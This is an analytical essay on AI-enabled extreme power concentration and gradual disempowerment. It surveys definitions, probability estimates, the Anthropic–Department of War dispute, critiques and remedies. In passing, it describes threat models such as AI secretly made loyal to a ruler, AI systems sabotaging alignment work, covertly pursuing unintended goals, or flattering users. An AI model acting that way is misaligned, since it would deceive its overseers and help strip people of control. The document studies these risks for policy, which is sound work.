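Extreme power concentration has not happened yet, so researchers cannot count cases of it as CLTR counts AI incidents. To estimate how likely it is, they must decide what would count as an example and then rely largely on judgement. In 2026, two researchers worked on the definition, and another author tried to estimate the probabilities.

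### A definition in three parts

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs understood power much as the sociologist Max Weber did, as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. They called a concentration of power extreme if AI lets one actor or a small group acquire the power, they use it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the resulting order sustains itself so well that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

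One way to acquire such power is to have better AI than everyone else. A lead might grow gradually, or suddenly if one laboratory's AI begins to improve itself. Someone could also suddenly take control of an existing system by hacking it, secretly making it loyal to them, or using force.

Hardware matters too. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia had 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC made around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google controlled over two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. These companies depend on one another but are separate, so there are several bottlenecks with different owners. Even actors with the same AI may gain different amounts from it. For example, a government with a large secret police can do more with a surveillance tool than a dissident can.

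The resulting disempowerment might be political, economic or military, or it might affect what people know and believe. For example, a company that runs the AI behind a country's hospitals and tax offices could dictate terms to the government. But the definition requires the actor to use its power against most people, so it excludes a company that could take over the world but chooses not to. This exclusion is awkward because everyone else would still depend on the company's restraint.

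Stead and Hobbs listed five ways such an order could become entrenched:

- A ruler with loyal AI no longer needs generals and senior officials, who might otherwise remove him.
- People lose the leverage they had as workers, soldiers and customers.
- A lead in AI keeps growing, so no rival can catch up.
- AI systems preserve a leader's values after the leader dies.
- Society cannot function without the AI that its rulers control.

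The first four resemble the causes of lock-in that Forethought studied. Dependence on AI could also arise from ordinary purchases, without anyone planning to entrench a regime.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* tells a fictional story that meets all three conditions fairly clearly. An American company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The government, afraid of China, puts all American AI development under a council. Apex gets three of the council's nine seats and supplies its security systems and AI advisers. By 2035, the American economy has tripled while other countries have stagnated. The executives of Apex and one other company control nearly everything that officials, journalists and voters learn, and they could seize the council openly but don't need to.

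A coup confined to the United States is harder to classify, because Stead and Hobbs describe the extreme risk as global and Americans are only about 4% of humanity. 80,000 Hours similarly points out that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so someone who seized even the most powerful government might still be far from controlling the future.

The table applies the definition to both cases and to a real dispute from 2026. The verdicts are interpretations.

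| Case | Does AI give a small group power? | Does it disempower a majority? | Is the result entrenched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Apex story | Yes, through better AI and control of the council's systems | Yes, because most people lose any real say | Probably, since rivals have fallen behind and few people can see what is happening |
| A coup confined to the United States | Yes | Of Americans, but not of humanity | Possibly, though foreign powers could still contest it |
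| Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War | Not yet, but it concerns who controls military AI | No | No |

### The Anthropic dispute

Stead and Hobbs called Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) a warning shot. Anthropic had refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, according to Investor.bg's *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bulgarian version of a Bloomberg column by Gautam Mukunda. The company had not refused all military work, and its systems had reportedly helped capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

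The dispute meets neither of the last two conditions, so it is at most a warning about the first, and it can be read as a warning about either side. Fully autonomous weapons would remove soldiers' chance to refuse an order, so a department that could make every supplier drop its objections would gain a dangerous kind of control. But if Anthropic always prevailed, an unelected company would decide what a democracy's armed forces may do.

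Davidson and colleagues had hoped that terms in government contracts would restrain a head of state. Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier may be willing to insist on such terms, but that does little if another supplier will accept the work. Competition makes each AI company less dangerous, but it also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which had signed a contract worth up to $200 million the year before, according to Investor.bg.

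Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company. In a CBS interview, he suggested oversight or joint governance by several elected governments, which he thought would take years to arrange. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, which quotes the interview, objects that he offers the public a say in how companies use AI but not in whether they build it.

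### The 80,000 Hours profile

Rose Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours (2025, updated that December), which contains the Apex story, concerns futures in which a small number of people make all the important decisions. This is stricter than Stead and Hobbs's definition in one respect, since an actor could disempower most people without making all the important decisions. But the profile treats harm and permanence as likely consequences and argues for each separately.

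This has a practical advantage, because observers could in principle find out whether a few people were making all the important decisions, but could not know that an arrangement was irreversible until many attempts to reverse it had failed. Governments that waited for proof of entrenchment would recognise the danger only when it was too late to act.

The profile also sorts the causes differently. Stead and Hobbs follow a sequence from gaining power to keeping it, whereas 80,000 Hours describes three forces that strengthen one another:

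- **Power grabs.** Someone uses AI to take control of an existing institution, most obviously through a coup.
- **Economic forces.** If AI companies pay most of a government's taxes, the government has less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. One company or country might also grow richer than the rest of the world combined.
- **Epistemic interference.** People lose the ability to understand events and organise against them, perhaps because their AI advisers favour the companies that built them.

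Money can buy influence over what people believe, which makes a power grab easier, and a successful grab brings more money. Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagreed about which force matters most, and the profile calls the third the least well studied.

The two accounts are not fully independent, so they support each other less than they might seem to. Stead and Hobbs thanked Hadshar for comments on their definition. She is a researcher at Forethought, according to 80,000 Hours, and she co-wrote the coup report with Davidson and Finnveden.

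*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* distinguishes power concentration from what it calls a power shift, in which many actors still hold power but none are human. Most people could be powerless in either case, but only concentration leaves a small group in charge.

### The routes to 23%

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), an author who signs as nonplus estimated a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. The piece appeared in Forethought's newsletter, and nonplus linked to it on the discussion forum LessWrong on 26 November. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. It therefore excludes an AI takeover against everyone's wishes.

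The limit of 25 people is clear but somewhat arbitrary. It would exclude a ruling committee of 30 but not one of 24, though the difference would hardly be noticeable to the people they ruled. Stead and Hobbs set no such limit. Their "actor" could be a whole government or company, so some outcomes that meet their definition would not count towards the 23%.

Presidents, prime ministers or autocrats play a part in most of that 23%. nonplus gives the highest probabilities to two routes. In one, an autocratic state pulls ahead of democratic countries in AI, and in the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders come to about 8%.

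An autocracy might rank so high because an autocrat already rules with few domestic checks, which leaves foreign competition as the main obstacle. That obstacle is large at present, since China has far less computing power than the United States. A democratic head of government commands the army but has to overcome courts, legislators and soldiers who might refuse orders. An AI company could replace those soldiers with loyal machines but has no authority to deploy them. A partnership between the two would have both the machines and the authority, so its main obstacle would be everyone else who could still object, including rival companies.

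A company leader acting alone has to get past the company's home government, which, according to nonplus, can see the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. nonplus gives this as the main reason the company routes have such a low total estimate.

A simple calculation shows how much time the government might have to act. If a company earned 1% of world income, which 80,000 Hours says no company does yet, and its income grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, it would need about 39 years to reach 99%. A country starting with a quarter of world income and growing at the same rate as the company would need about 24 years. Faster growth would shorten both periods, but the company would still need about 60% longer than the country, and its government could tax it or break it up at any point.

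Governments do not always use such power promptly, however. Investor.bg's version of Mukunda's column gives the example of the British East India Company, which collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's. It raised taxes in Bengal during a famine that killed at least a million people. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of MPs owned its shares or took its money. Britain nationalised the company after the Indian uprising of 1857. Its power was not extreme by Stead and Hobbs's definition, because a stronger actor eventually took it away, even though the company had by then plundered and ruled much of India for over a century.

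The East India Company gained time by giving politicians a stake in its success, and AI companies could do the same. *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reports that 75% of the foreign policy experts surveyed expected companies and other nonstate actors to gain leverage over states by 2035. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI. A company with more leverage might persuade a government to delay acting until it was too late, even if the company could not defeat an army.

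The 8% figure also depends on how one classifies the routes. If a company's best way to get past its government is an alliance with the president, that risk counts towards the joint route. The low figure is therefore a poor reason to worry less about AI companies, though it is some reason to watch their relations with heads of government.

It is also in tension with an argument in Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, which tentatively prefers that a government rather than a private company lead the first AGI project. Boards of directors were never meant to control political power, and a chief executive with AGI might outwit the board or collude with it. But a government that runs the project can no longer restrain it from outside, and nonplus's company figure is low because of that outside restraint. The argument is most persuasive if the first project will become a world government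 whoever leads it. If people can still prevent that, a private project under a separate government may be safer.

### How the guesses combine

The estimates mix nonplus's gut feelings about the routes with the output of a simple model, whose inputs are more detailed gut feelings. In an invented example of how this kind of mixture behaves, a company leader can succeed only if four things happen, each with a probability that takes the earlier ones into account.

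| Step | Lower guess | Higher guess |
|---|---|---|
| One company gains a very large lead | 30% | 40% |
| Its leader tries to take control | 30% | 40% |
| The company's government fails to stop it | 20% | 30% |
| Other countries fail to stop it | 50% | 60% |
| **All four happen** | **0.9%** | **2.9%** |

Few people could say whether 30% or 40% is the better guess for the first step, but raising every step by ten percentage points triples the result. Suppose the author's gut feeling about the whole route is 5%, and the author averages that with the model's answer. The average is 3% with the lower guesses and 4% with the higher ones. It looks more stable than the model's answer only because most of it comes from the gut feeling.

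The model can still be useful because it requires the author to identify which step is the main obstacle, and a reader who disagrees can change that step and keep the others. It also guards against treating related steps as independent. For example, a government is more likely to fail against a company with a two-year lead than against one with a two-month lead, so the third guess has to account for the size of the lead.

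### From a conditional to an overall probability

The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved. To get an overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely those two conditions are, and what might happen without them:

Overall risk = *S* × [*A* × *c* + (1 − *A*) × *m*] + (1 − *S*) × *n*

Here *S* is the chance of superintelligence this century, *A* is the chance that researchers solve alignment if it arrives, and *c* is nonplus's estimate. *m* is the chance that fewer than 25 people gain control if superintelligence arrives but alignment isn't solved, and *n* is the chance that they do if superintelligence doesn't arrive. All values below except the 23% are illustrative, and each row changes one input while the others keep their central values.

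| Input | Central value | Range tried | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c*: control by fewer than 25 people, if both conditions hold | 23% | 10–40% | 5.9–18.5% |
| *A*: alignment solved | 60% | 30–90% | 7.6–15.1% |
| *S*: superintelligence this century | 70% | 50–90% | 8.4–14.3% |
| *m*: the same outcome without alignment | 5% | 1–10% | 10.2–12.8% |
| *n*: the same outcome without superintelligence | 1% | 0–3% | 11.1–12.0% |

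With the central values, the overall risk is about 11%, half the headline figure. The conditional estimate affects the result most. Each percentage point added to it raises the overall risk by 0.42 points (0.7 × 0.6), more than a point added to any other input does, and its tested range spans 30 points. For a reader who was fairly confident of the 23% but had no idea whether researchers would solve alignment, *A* would matter more.

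Surveys do not settle *S* either. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could perform all human tasks by 2047. When the same survey asked about automating all human occupations, the 50% date was 2116. The two dates differ by 69 years depending on the wording, and neither question was about superintelligence.

The row for alignment also shows that solving one problem can make the other more likely. In this example, raising *A* from 30% to 90% doubles the risk that a few people take control, because their AI would obey them. This is a good reason to settle who may give orders to powerful AI before it becomes reliably obedient, but not to neglect alignment, since an AI takeover could disempower everybody, including the 25.

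### What the estimate is worth

Even if the outcome eventually becomes known, it will provide little evidence about whether 23% was a good estimate. If no group of fewer than 25 people ever takes control, that outcome would be only 1.17 times as likely under an estimate of 10% as under 23% (0.90/0.77). Forecasters can't check this estimate against hundreds of outcomes, as they can with daily weather forecasts.

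The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total. If nonplus is too pessimistic about every route by the same factor, the total is wrong but the order doesn't change. The order could still be wrong if nonplus understands some routes better than others. Forecasters may, for example, know much more about American AI companies than about decision-making in Beijing.

Other published figures are hard to compare with it. Davidson's rough 10% for a coup in the United States concerns one country, and the coup's leaders might never control the future of people elsewhere. Another LessWrong post, *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, gives a probability above 50% that the current path leads by default to stable autocracy. That outcome could involve many separate autocracies, each with a large ruling class. In the post's simulation, the period for preventing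 it ends around 2027, though the author expects to be wrong in specific ways.

The Council on Foreign Relations survey had many respondents, but it asked about something much less extreme. Forty-six percent expected that by 2035 only a few actors would be able to develop the most advanced AI, while 54% expected that dozens of states and other groups would be able to. These are shares of experts, not probabilities, and "a few actors" could still mean several companies with thousands of staff. But the split suggests that a precise forecast of who will control superintelligence requires an assumption about whether advanced AI will stay expensive, which experts are almost evenly divided on.

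### Whether safety needs some concentration

Preventing extreme power concentration could conflict with preventing other disasters. If superintelligence lets anyone design cheap weapons that can kill millions, and defences cannot keep up, somebody has to stop the most capable systems from spreading. That requires the ability to find and shut down secret projects, as Dafoe had suggested in 2018. 80,000 Hours adds that a single developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, and that a single dominant country would remove the risk of war between great powers.

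To see the argument's strength and limits, suppose each holder of a dangerous AI independently has a 0.1% chance of using it for a catastrophic attack each year.

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

In this example, reducing the number of holders from 1,000 to five removes almost all of the risk, while going from five to one removes very little more. The case for limiting access is therefore much stronger than the case for a monopoly. The calculation also treats all holders as equally likely to attack, though a terrorist group is far more likely to do so than a government that answers to a parliament.

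Many people could share control of AI even if there were only a few systems. A legislature could set the rules for a single national system, or several governments could jointly control an international one. The rules for either system could require many people to approve its most dangerous uses. Such arrangements are hard to maintain because the officials who run a system day to day know more about it than the people who vote on its rules.

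80,000 Hours also replies that regulation, treaties and technical progress could manage the other risks without a dictator, and that a contest to become the sole power might make everyone more reckless. Some measures, such as audits for hidden goals, avoid the conflict between preventing concentration and reducing the other risks. The profile leaves open whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks from AI overall.

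### How many people work on the problem

80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working to reduce the risk of AI-enabled power concentration, not all of them full-time. Some people in the field estimate that perhaps a dozen work on it full-time. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public round of grants for the subject, worth $4 million. Stead and Hobbs also call the issue neglected because relatively few organisations work on it.

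These counts depend heavily on who qualifies. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that many officials, lawyers, academics and campaigners work against concentrated power in general. A competition lawyer who breaks up a technology company may do more to prevent the outcome in the Apex story than someone who writes about superintelligence, but would not appear in the count. Researchers who test AI models for hidden loyalties may or may not count, depending on whether they call their subject power concentration or security. A dozen is a believable count of the people who work full-time on the most extreme outcome, but far more people do work that would help prevent it.

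The people making these claims also have an interest in them, since a neglected problem is easier to raise money for, though the claims may still be true. The field's small size is a reason to expand it only if more people would help, and 80,000 Hours is cautious about that. It advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, partly because publicity could inspire ambitious people to seek power or start a scramble for it. Some safeguards could also shift the danger from one group to another. For instance, stricter government oversight of AI companies would make it harder for a company to seize power but might make it easier for the officials overseeing it. If nonplus is right that most of the risk involves heads of government, this would often be a bad trade unless legislatures and courts gained as much oversight as the executive.

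## 2025 to 2026: Does the danger need someone who seeks power?

Most of the routes behind nonplus's 23% estimate begin with somebody who wants control. In January 2025, six researchers argued that people could permanently lose control of their civilisation even if nobody set out to take it. *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their paper for a leading machine-learning conference, calls this gradual disempowerment. None of the five organisations wrote the paper, but it became the version of the systemic account that critics and defenders debate.

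People influence institutions directly by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly because institutions need them. An army needs recruits, a treasury needs taxpayers, and even a bad idea needs living believers to pass it on. Kulveit and colleagues thought this dependence had kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, and that institutions could drift from those interests once AI filled these roles instead.

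As a simple example with invented figures, suppose a government spends £10,000 more on a girl's education, and this raises her lifetime earnings by £40,000. At a tax rate of 30%, the treasury gets £12,000 back, so even a government that cared nothing for children would pay for the schooling. If competition from AI cuts the gain in earnings to £10,000, the treasury gets back only £3,000. The girl's education then depends on whether ministers care about her or need her parents' votes.

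Kulveit and colleagues expected similar changes in the economy, culture and the state, and they expected people who lost influence in one to be less able to defend it in the others. People without wages have less money to support a newspaper or a political party. If AI also produces most of what they read and watch, they may come to see their loss of influence as normal. A government that no longer depends on them has less reason to protect their incomes. Managers and officials who keep people involved anyway risk losing out to rivals who don't.

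### One government, two explanations

A country could automate its tax office, then its benefits agency, then most of its army. Each step would save money, and for ten years citizens would notice little except shorter queues.

In the agent-centric version, the president has the contracts changed so that the new systems obey him instead of the law. The officials who might have objected have retired, and nobody has replaced them. When he expects to lose an election, he cancels it. The tax office freezes his opponents' bank accounts overnight, and the army's machines guard the parliament building. Rose Hadshar, a co-author of the coup report, described a president much like this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She added that AI systems might have no good way to blow the whistle on him.

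In the systemic version, nobody touches the contracts. A minister abolishes officials' three-week review of benefit decisions because the AI nearly always gets them right. Data centres pay a growing share of the country's taxes, so the treasury listens to their owners more than to voters. AI drafts the laws because no human can follow them all. Elections take place on time, and the losers leave office. But all new governments find that changing course would let rival countries overtake their own, and after twenty years the president has little more power than the voters.

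Both versions depend on the same changes in what a state needs. In 2026, Dean Ball, whose team at OpenAI studies how free societies should adapt to AI, described how a state may soon be able to use force without willing soldiers, raise money from data centres instead of people's work, and run much of its bureaucracy automatically. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* likewise treats the automation of labour as the main cause of concentration. The accounts therefore differ more on who will still be in charge afterwards than on what AI will do.

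A slow drift could also make a sudden seizure of power easier. Stead and Hobbs pointed out that someone with privileged access to AI in public administration and law enforcement could use it to overwhelm the usual checks on power. In the example, the minister who abolished the benefits review removed people who might have refused to obey a dictator, though she had no wish to help one.

Hadshar expects a mixture. In one of her stories, Americans still vote, but political parties choose their candidates with biased AI systems from big technology companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who promises the best handouts wins. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment. The oligarchs sought power but didn't need a coup, and most voters are content because they are getting richer.

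In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, Hadshar separated whether anyone intends to concentrate power from how fast it happens. A group of politicians might carry out a ten-year plan to become dictators. Companies competing for users might release extremely persuasive AI before anyone had a defence against it, and unintentionally disempower most people within months. She thought intention was more important than speed, though she saw it as a matter of degree. The term "gradual disempowerment" can therefore mislead, because a systemic loss of control could also be quick.

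### Where the organisations stand

The table compares the five organisations' main works with gradual disempowerment. The entries are interpretations, and an organisation that has used both accounts has two rows.

| Source | Who or what acts | Mechanism | Speed | First safeguard to fail | Preferred remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Nobody in particular | AI replaces human participation | Years or decades | Institutions' need for people | Preserve human influence |
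| GovAI | Firms and states under pressure | Competition makes caution costly | Years | Restraint among rivals | Coordination and societal adaptation |
| CAIS, 2023 | Competing AI users, then AI systems | Selection for selfish traits | Many generations of AI | Human checks on AI's work | Regulation and cooperation |
| CAIS, 2025 | A state seeking dominance | AI research that speeds itself up | Months or years | The balance between great powers | The threat of sabotage |
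| CAIF | Many interacting AI agents | Conflict, miscoordination or collusion | Seconds to years | Tests of one agent at a time | Testing and monitoring agents together |
| Forethought on coups | A president, officers or an executive | Obedient AI replaces people who could refuse | Years to prepare, perhaps days to carry out | Refusal by soldiers and officials | Audits and divided control |
| Hadshar at Forethought | Powerful people and market forces | Wealth, power grabs and confusion reinforce one another | Months to decades | The public's grasp of events | Protect several kinds of check |
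| CLTR, 2023 | Companies and officials | Commercial concentration and routine delegation | Long term | Officials' own judgement | Early rules and public computing power |
| CLTR, 2025–26 | Misbehaving AI systems | Covert pursuit of unintended goals | Minutes to months | Users' supervision | Incident reports and emergency powers |

Of the four organisations that study institutions directly, GovAI is closest to the systemic account, because its idea of structural risk does not require anyone to seek power. But Dafoe's first agenda also covered rulers who use AI to entrench themselves. CAIF also looks mainly at systems, but it thinks a group of AI agents might come to act as a single agent.

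CAIS and CLTR both moved towards agent-centric accounts as their advice became more specific. Their proposals partly explain the shift, since a threat of sabotage has to deter somebody and incident reports have to describe specific events. Governments may therefore hear more about agent-centric dangers simply because those are easier to act on.

Forethought holds both accounts most openly. It published the coup report and also interviewed Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, for *Is Gradual Disempowerment Inevitable?*. In December 2025, Hadshar, who co-wrote the coup report, and Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA, who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, discussed checks and balances, coups and politics after AGI on Forethought's podcast.

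Hadshar's notes in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* develop an idea of Ammann's that could connect the accounts, though Hadshar warned that Ammann would probably put it differently. The idea is that AI undermines checks on power that used to work at a human scale. Some are formal, such as courts and elections. Others are practical, such as the spread of money, weapons and the ability to earn a living among many people. Checks on power also depend on people having access to information, and on the truth often being more convincing than a lie.

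Hadshar thought that losing one kind of check makes the others easier to remove. In the example, citizens whose wages no longer matter cannot bring the country to a halt by striking when the president cancels the election, and they have less money for lawyers or journalists. It makes little difference to them whether somebody planned the loss of their wages.

### Would good advice stop the drift?

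The main criticism of gradual disempowerment is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would foresee it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, argues that the most convincing versions of the scenario either rely on misaligned AI or leave some humans with most of the power. Its author guessed that the disempowerment of all humans despite aligned AI was about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

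The first criticism is that even if AI did all the work and wages disappeared, the income would go to the machines' owners, who by default are human. If AI systems earned wages, developers could keep adding more systems until competition pushed their pay down to the cost of running them. Governments could also tax AI's income and give the money to people. Human owners would then still decide what companies produce and what culture to pay for. But most people own little capital, so this argument is much weaker for a worker with no savings than for humanity as a whole.

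*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* suggests that a truthful superintelligence would protect leaders best of all, because it could warn Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI companies if they were about to lose their power. Perhaps a few dozen people would have to cooperate, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements.

Repetition makes cooperation easier. The courier firms from the prisoner's dilemma both speed if they play the game only once. Suppose instead that they play every week, and that if either firm speeds once, the other will speed in every later week. A firm that speeds gains 2 this week, because it earns 8 instead of 6, but loses 3 in every later week, because it earns 3 instead of 6. Careful driving is then stable if each firm values next week's profit at 40% or more of this week's. It would not be stable if a single good week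 let one firm bankrupt the other, or if speeding went unnoticed for years. Leaders racing to build superintelligence could face both problems.

Defenders of the systemic account reply that advice is of little use to someone who would lose to rivals by following it. They imagine two rival groups that each tell their AI to become as powerful as possible. One group also tells its AI to keep people in charge, which slows it down. If only the stronger group survives, it will be the one that gave up control. Critics ask why the weaker group could not survive as well.

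The answer depends on how much human control slows a group's growth. Suppose both groups start with equal resources and the first doubles its resources every year. If the second grows by 90% a year, it still has 37% of the combined total after ten years, which may be enough to defend itself. If it grows by only 50% a year, it has about 5%. These growth rates are invented, and nobody knows how much keeping people in charge of advanced AI would slow growth. The slowdown could be small if people set only the broad goals, and large if they have to approve every decision.

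Defenders also doubt that leaders are as free as the criticism assumes. A chief executive keeps the job partly by serving the company, and a board may replace one who gives up profit to preserve human control. Leaders' AI advisers may have limits too. A minister's AI might tell her that only a drastic reform of government would restore human influence, but refuse to help her carry it out because of rules the government has set for it. A comment on *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* adds that people building AGI partly deceive themselves about how much control they have, for example when patriotism persuades them that their country must finish first.

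*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also sets out a stronger version of the theory it criticises. In this version, around 20 leading AI companies compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt their models for customers. Many people prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant risks. They come to believe that AI systems should sometimes pursue their own aims, even when those aims are worthless by human standards. A minority keep truthful AI advisers, but they use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth shrinks. The author found this version more convincing than expected, but only perhaps plausible.

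That scenario requires AI to stay imperfectly aligned for many years without trying to seize power. According to the same notes, this may not last, because developers could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a person. If the systems were fairly trustworthy, they would probably make their successors more so. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The systemic account is most distinctive in the case between these two, where AI does what earns a reward but isn't really trying to help.

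The critics have the better case that the few dozen people at the top would keep their power. A president with a truthful adviser and loyal machines has both the motive and the means to stay in charge, and defenders have not shown in detail how competition would remove everyone in that position. But the critics largely concede the argument about everyone else. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* accepts that markets and competition could disempower most people without a coup, while those who own capital or control AI keep their power. For people outside that group, it would hardly matter whether the outcome is called concentration or disempowerment.

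Another point in the notes is that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. That is reasonable as long as somebody can take the decisions back if the AI's judgement proves bad. A further point is that people can postpone work on a slow problem, because they will understand it better later and will have AI to help. This assumes that they will be held back by a lack of understanding, but Huang and Manning's argument for sharing AI's wealth early suggests that they may instead lack bargaining power.

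### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objected instead that theories of gradual loss include only feedback that makes things worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition, but people organise, strike, vote for new parties and sometimes break machines. Such reactions could slow the adoption of AI, reverse it in some countries or cause a major conflict.

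Jedlička also thought people would react both to what AI did and to what they expected it to do. A rumour can ruin a healthy bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Fear of superintelligence could likewise disrupt politics years before superintelligence exists, or even if it never does. He called such a disruption a social singularity, to distinguish it from a technological singularity.

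A small model can combine his criticism with the theory he criticises. Let *x* be the share of government decisions that AI makes. Each year, officials hand over 20% of the decisions still in human hands. The public also takes some back, but it needs political influence to demand this and trained staff to carry it out, and both shrink as AI takes over. Suppose the fraction of AI's decisions that people recover each year is therefore (1 − *x*)². The two flows balance when:

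*x* × (1 − *x*) = 0.2

The equation has two solutions, about 28% and 72%. If a government starts with no AI, AI's share of decisions settles at 28%, because opposition then reverses handovers as fast as officials make them. If a war or a financial crisis pushes the share above 72%, people no longer have enough influence or staff to reverse the change, and the share rises towards 100%. If officials hand over more than 25% of the remaining decisions each year, the share rises towards 100% from any starting point.

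In this invented model, opposition can stop a slow drift but still fail against a fast one. The order of events also matters, because strikes work only while employers need workers. Jedlička argues that people have always shaped the technologies they adopt, but that history is less reassuring here because those people still had work that others needed. Opposition could also help someone who wants power, for example if a president used riots against automation to justify rushing machines into the police.

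### Remedies that help and remedies that clash

Some remedies work whichever account is right, but others reduce one danger while leaving the other unchanged or making it worse. The ratings below are interpretations.

| Remedy | Against a deliberate seizure of power | Against an unplanned loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Help people to understand their own interests | Useful, because voters are less likely to back a would-be dictator | Useful, because people notice the loss earlier |
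| Keep trained people in important offices | Useful, because they can refuse orders | Useful, but rivals that drop them may move faster |
| Spread ownership of AI companies | Some use, though a ruler could confiscate the shares | Useful, because people keep an income without wages |
| Audit AI for secret loyalties | Very useful | Little use, because there is no secret master to find |
| Split powerful AI among several projects | Useful, because rivals can check one another | Possibly harmful, because they may also race |
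| Put powerful AI under one authority | Harmful, because there is only one thing to seize | Useful if it ends the race |

*Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power* argues for the first remedy. Control of information has played a large part in past coups and the decline of democracies. If people understood their own interests, a would-be ruler would struggle to win a referendum or a majority in parliament for giving up those interests. The note concedes that a sufficiently powerful government might go ahead despite being unpopular. Understanding is therefore most useful while people still have some other way to resist, which is Hadshar's point about checks that depend on each other.

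The last two remedies conflict directly. Davidson and colleagues faced the same trade-off over merging a country's AI projects. Under the systemic account, independent projects might race to remove human review as well as cut safety. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing powerful capabilities among several groups, but warns that wide distribution has its own risks.

*The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2026, favours dispersed control. It argues that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation, because an authoritarian government faces no domestic penalty for concentrating power, and that democracies should make use of their variety instead. This is a good reason not to copy China, but it doesn't explain how several American companies would stop racing one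 another.

The essay's proposal for access is more useful. People who want the most dangerous capabilities would need a licence, much as drivers do, and would have to prove who and where they are, but not their political loyalty. This could limit misuse without giving one organisation control of all AI. Whoever issues the licences would still have some power, and a government could abuse it by refusing licences to its opponents.

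Ball also rejected both a single centre of power and complete decentralisation. He compared a good political order to a solar system, in which bodies of different sizes hold each other in place. He wanted no company or small group of companies to control the economy, but he also thought society would be out of balance if any malicious person could easily harm thousands. For the few risks that require collective action, he wanted that action to be as narrow as possible. Ball wrote in a personal capacity, but he works for one of the companies his principle would restrain.

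One of his principles addresses both accounts. He wanted investigators to be able to trace any high-stakes AI action that affects other people's safety or property to a responsible person or organisation. A president would then find it harder to blame a machine for their own decisions, and a ministry could not automate a decision until nobody answered for it. But a person can be responsible for decisions without controlling them, as when an official signs 4,000 AI decisions a day without judging any of them.

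In the Future of Life Institute interview *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes*, Ammann describes the two failures to avoid as domination and chaos. The interview covers secure infrastructure and AI-assisted bargaining, which might let separate groups restrain each other without a common ruler. If rivals could verify that all of them had kept human review, none would have to drop it first. This would ease the conflict between the remedies, but it depends on reliable inspection, which was also the hardest part of MAIM.

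### Telling the two accounts apart

Both accounts predict that AI will replace workers, soldiers and officials, so automation doesn't favor either. It would be more useful to know who benefits and who can still change course. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test for structural risk applies here. If a country's courts recover their independence when one president leaves, the agent-centric account better explains their decline. The systemic account is the better explanation if successive governments from opposing parties promise to restore human review and all fail.

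Countries that tax data centres instead of wages will provide another test of the central claim of gradual disempowerment. Commenters on *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* argued about Norway, which grew rich from oil without becoming noticeably more authoritarian. One thought Norway would stay democratic and share the money even if oil made up 95% of its economy. If several rich democracies kept good schools and fair elections for a generation after their people's work had lost its value, the claim would look weak.

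The same commenter admitted that Norway is only one case, and its oil income is far below 95% of the economy. Norwegians also staff the army and the civil service, so the state still needs them. Another commenter replied that beliefs tend to follow incentives, and Europeans found justifications for enslaving Africans once their colonies needed cheap labour. On that view, generosity might last for years or decades before people began to ask why they were paying for it.

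The critics' view that good advice will work is easier to test, because it implies that leaders will act on a clear and trustworthy warning. A leader who ignores the warning and keeps power would be evidence for the agent-centric account, while leaders who believe it, try to change course and lose their jobs to less cautious rivals would be evidence for the systemic one.

A government could also run a drill in which it orders its benefits agency to make every decision without AI for a month. If the agency obeys the president but would have ignored the same order from parliament or a court, power has become concentrated. If none of the remaining staff know how to carry out the president's order, the president has lost power too.
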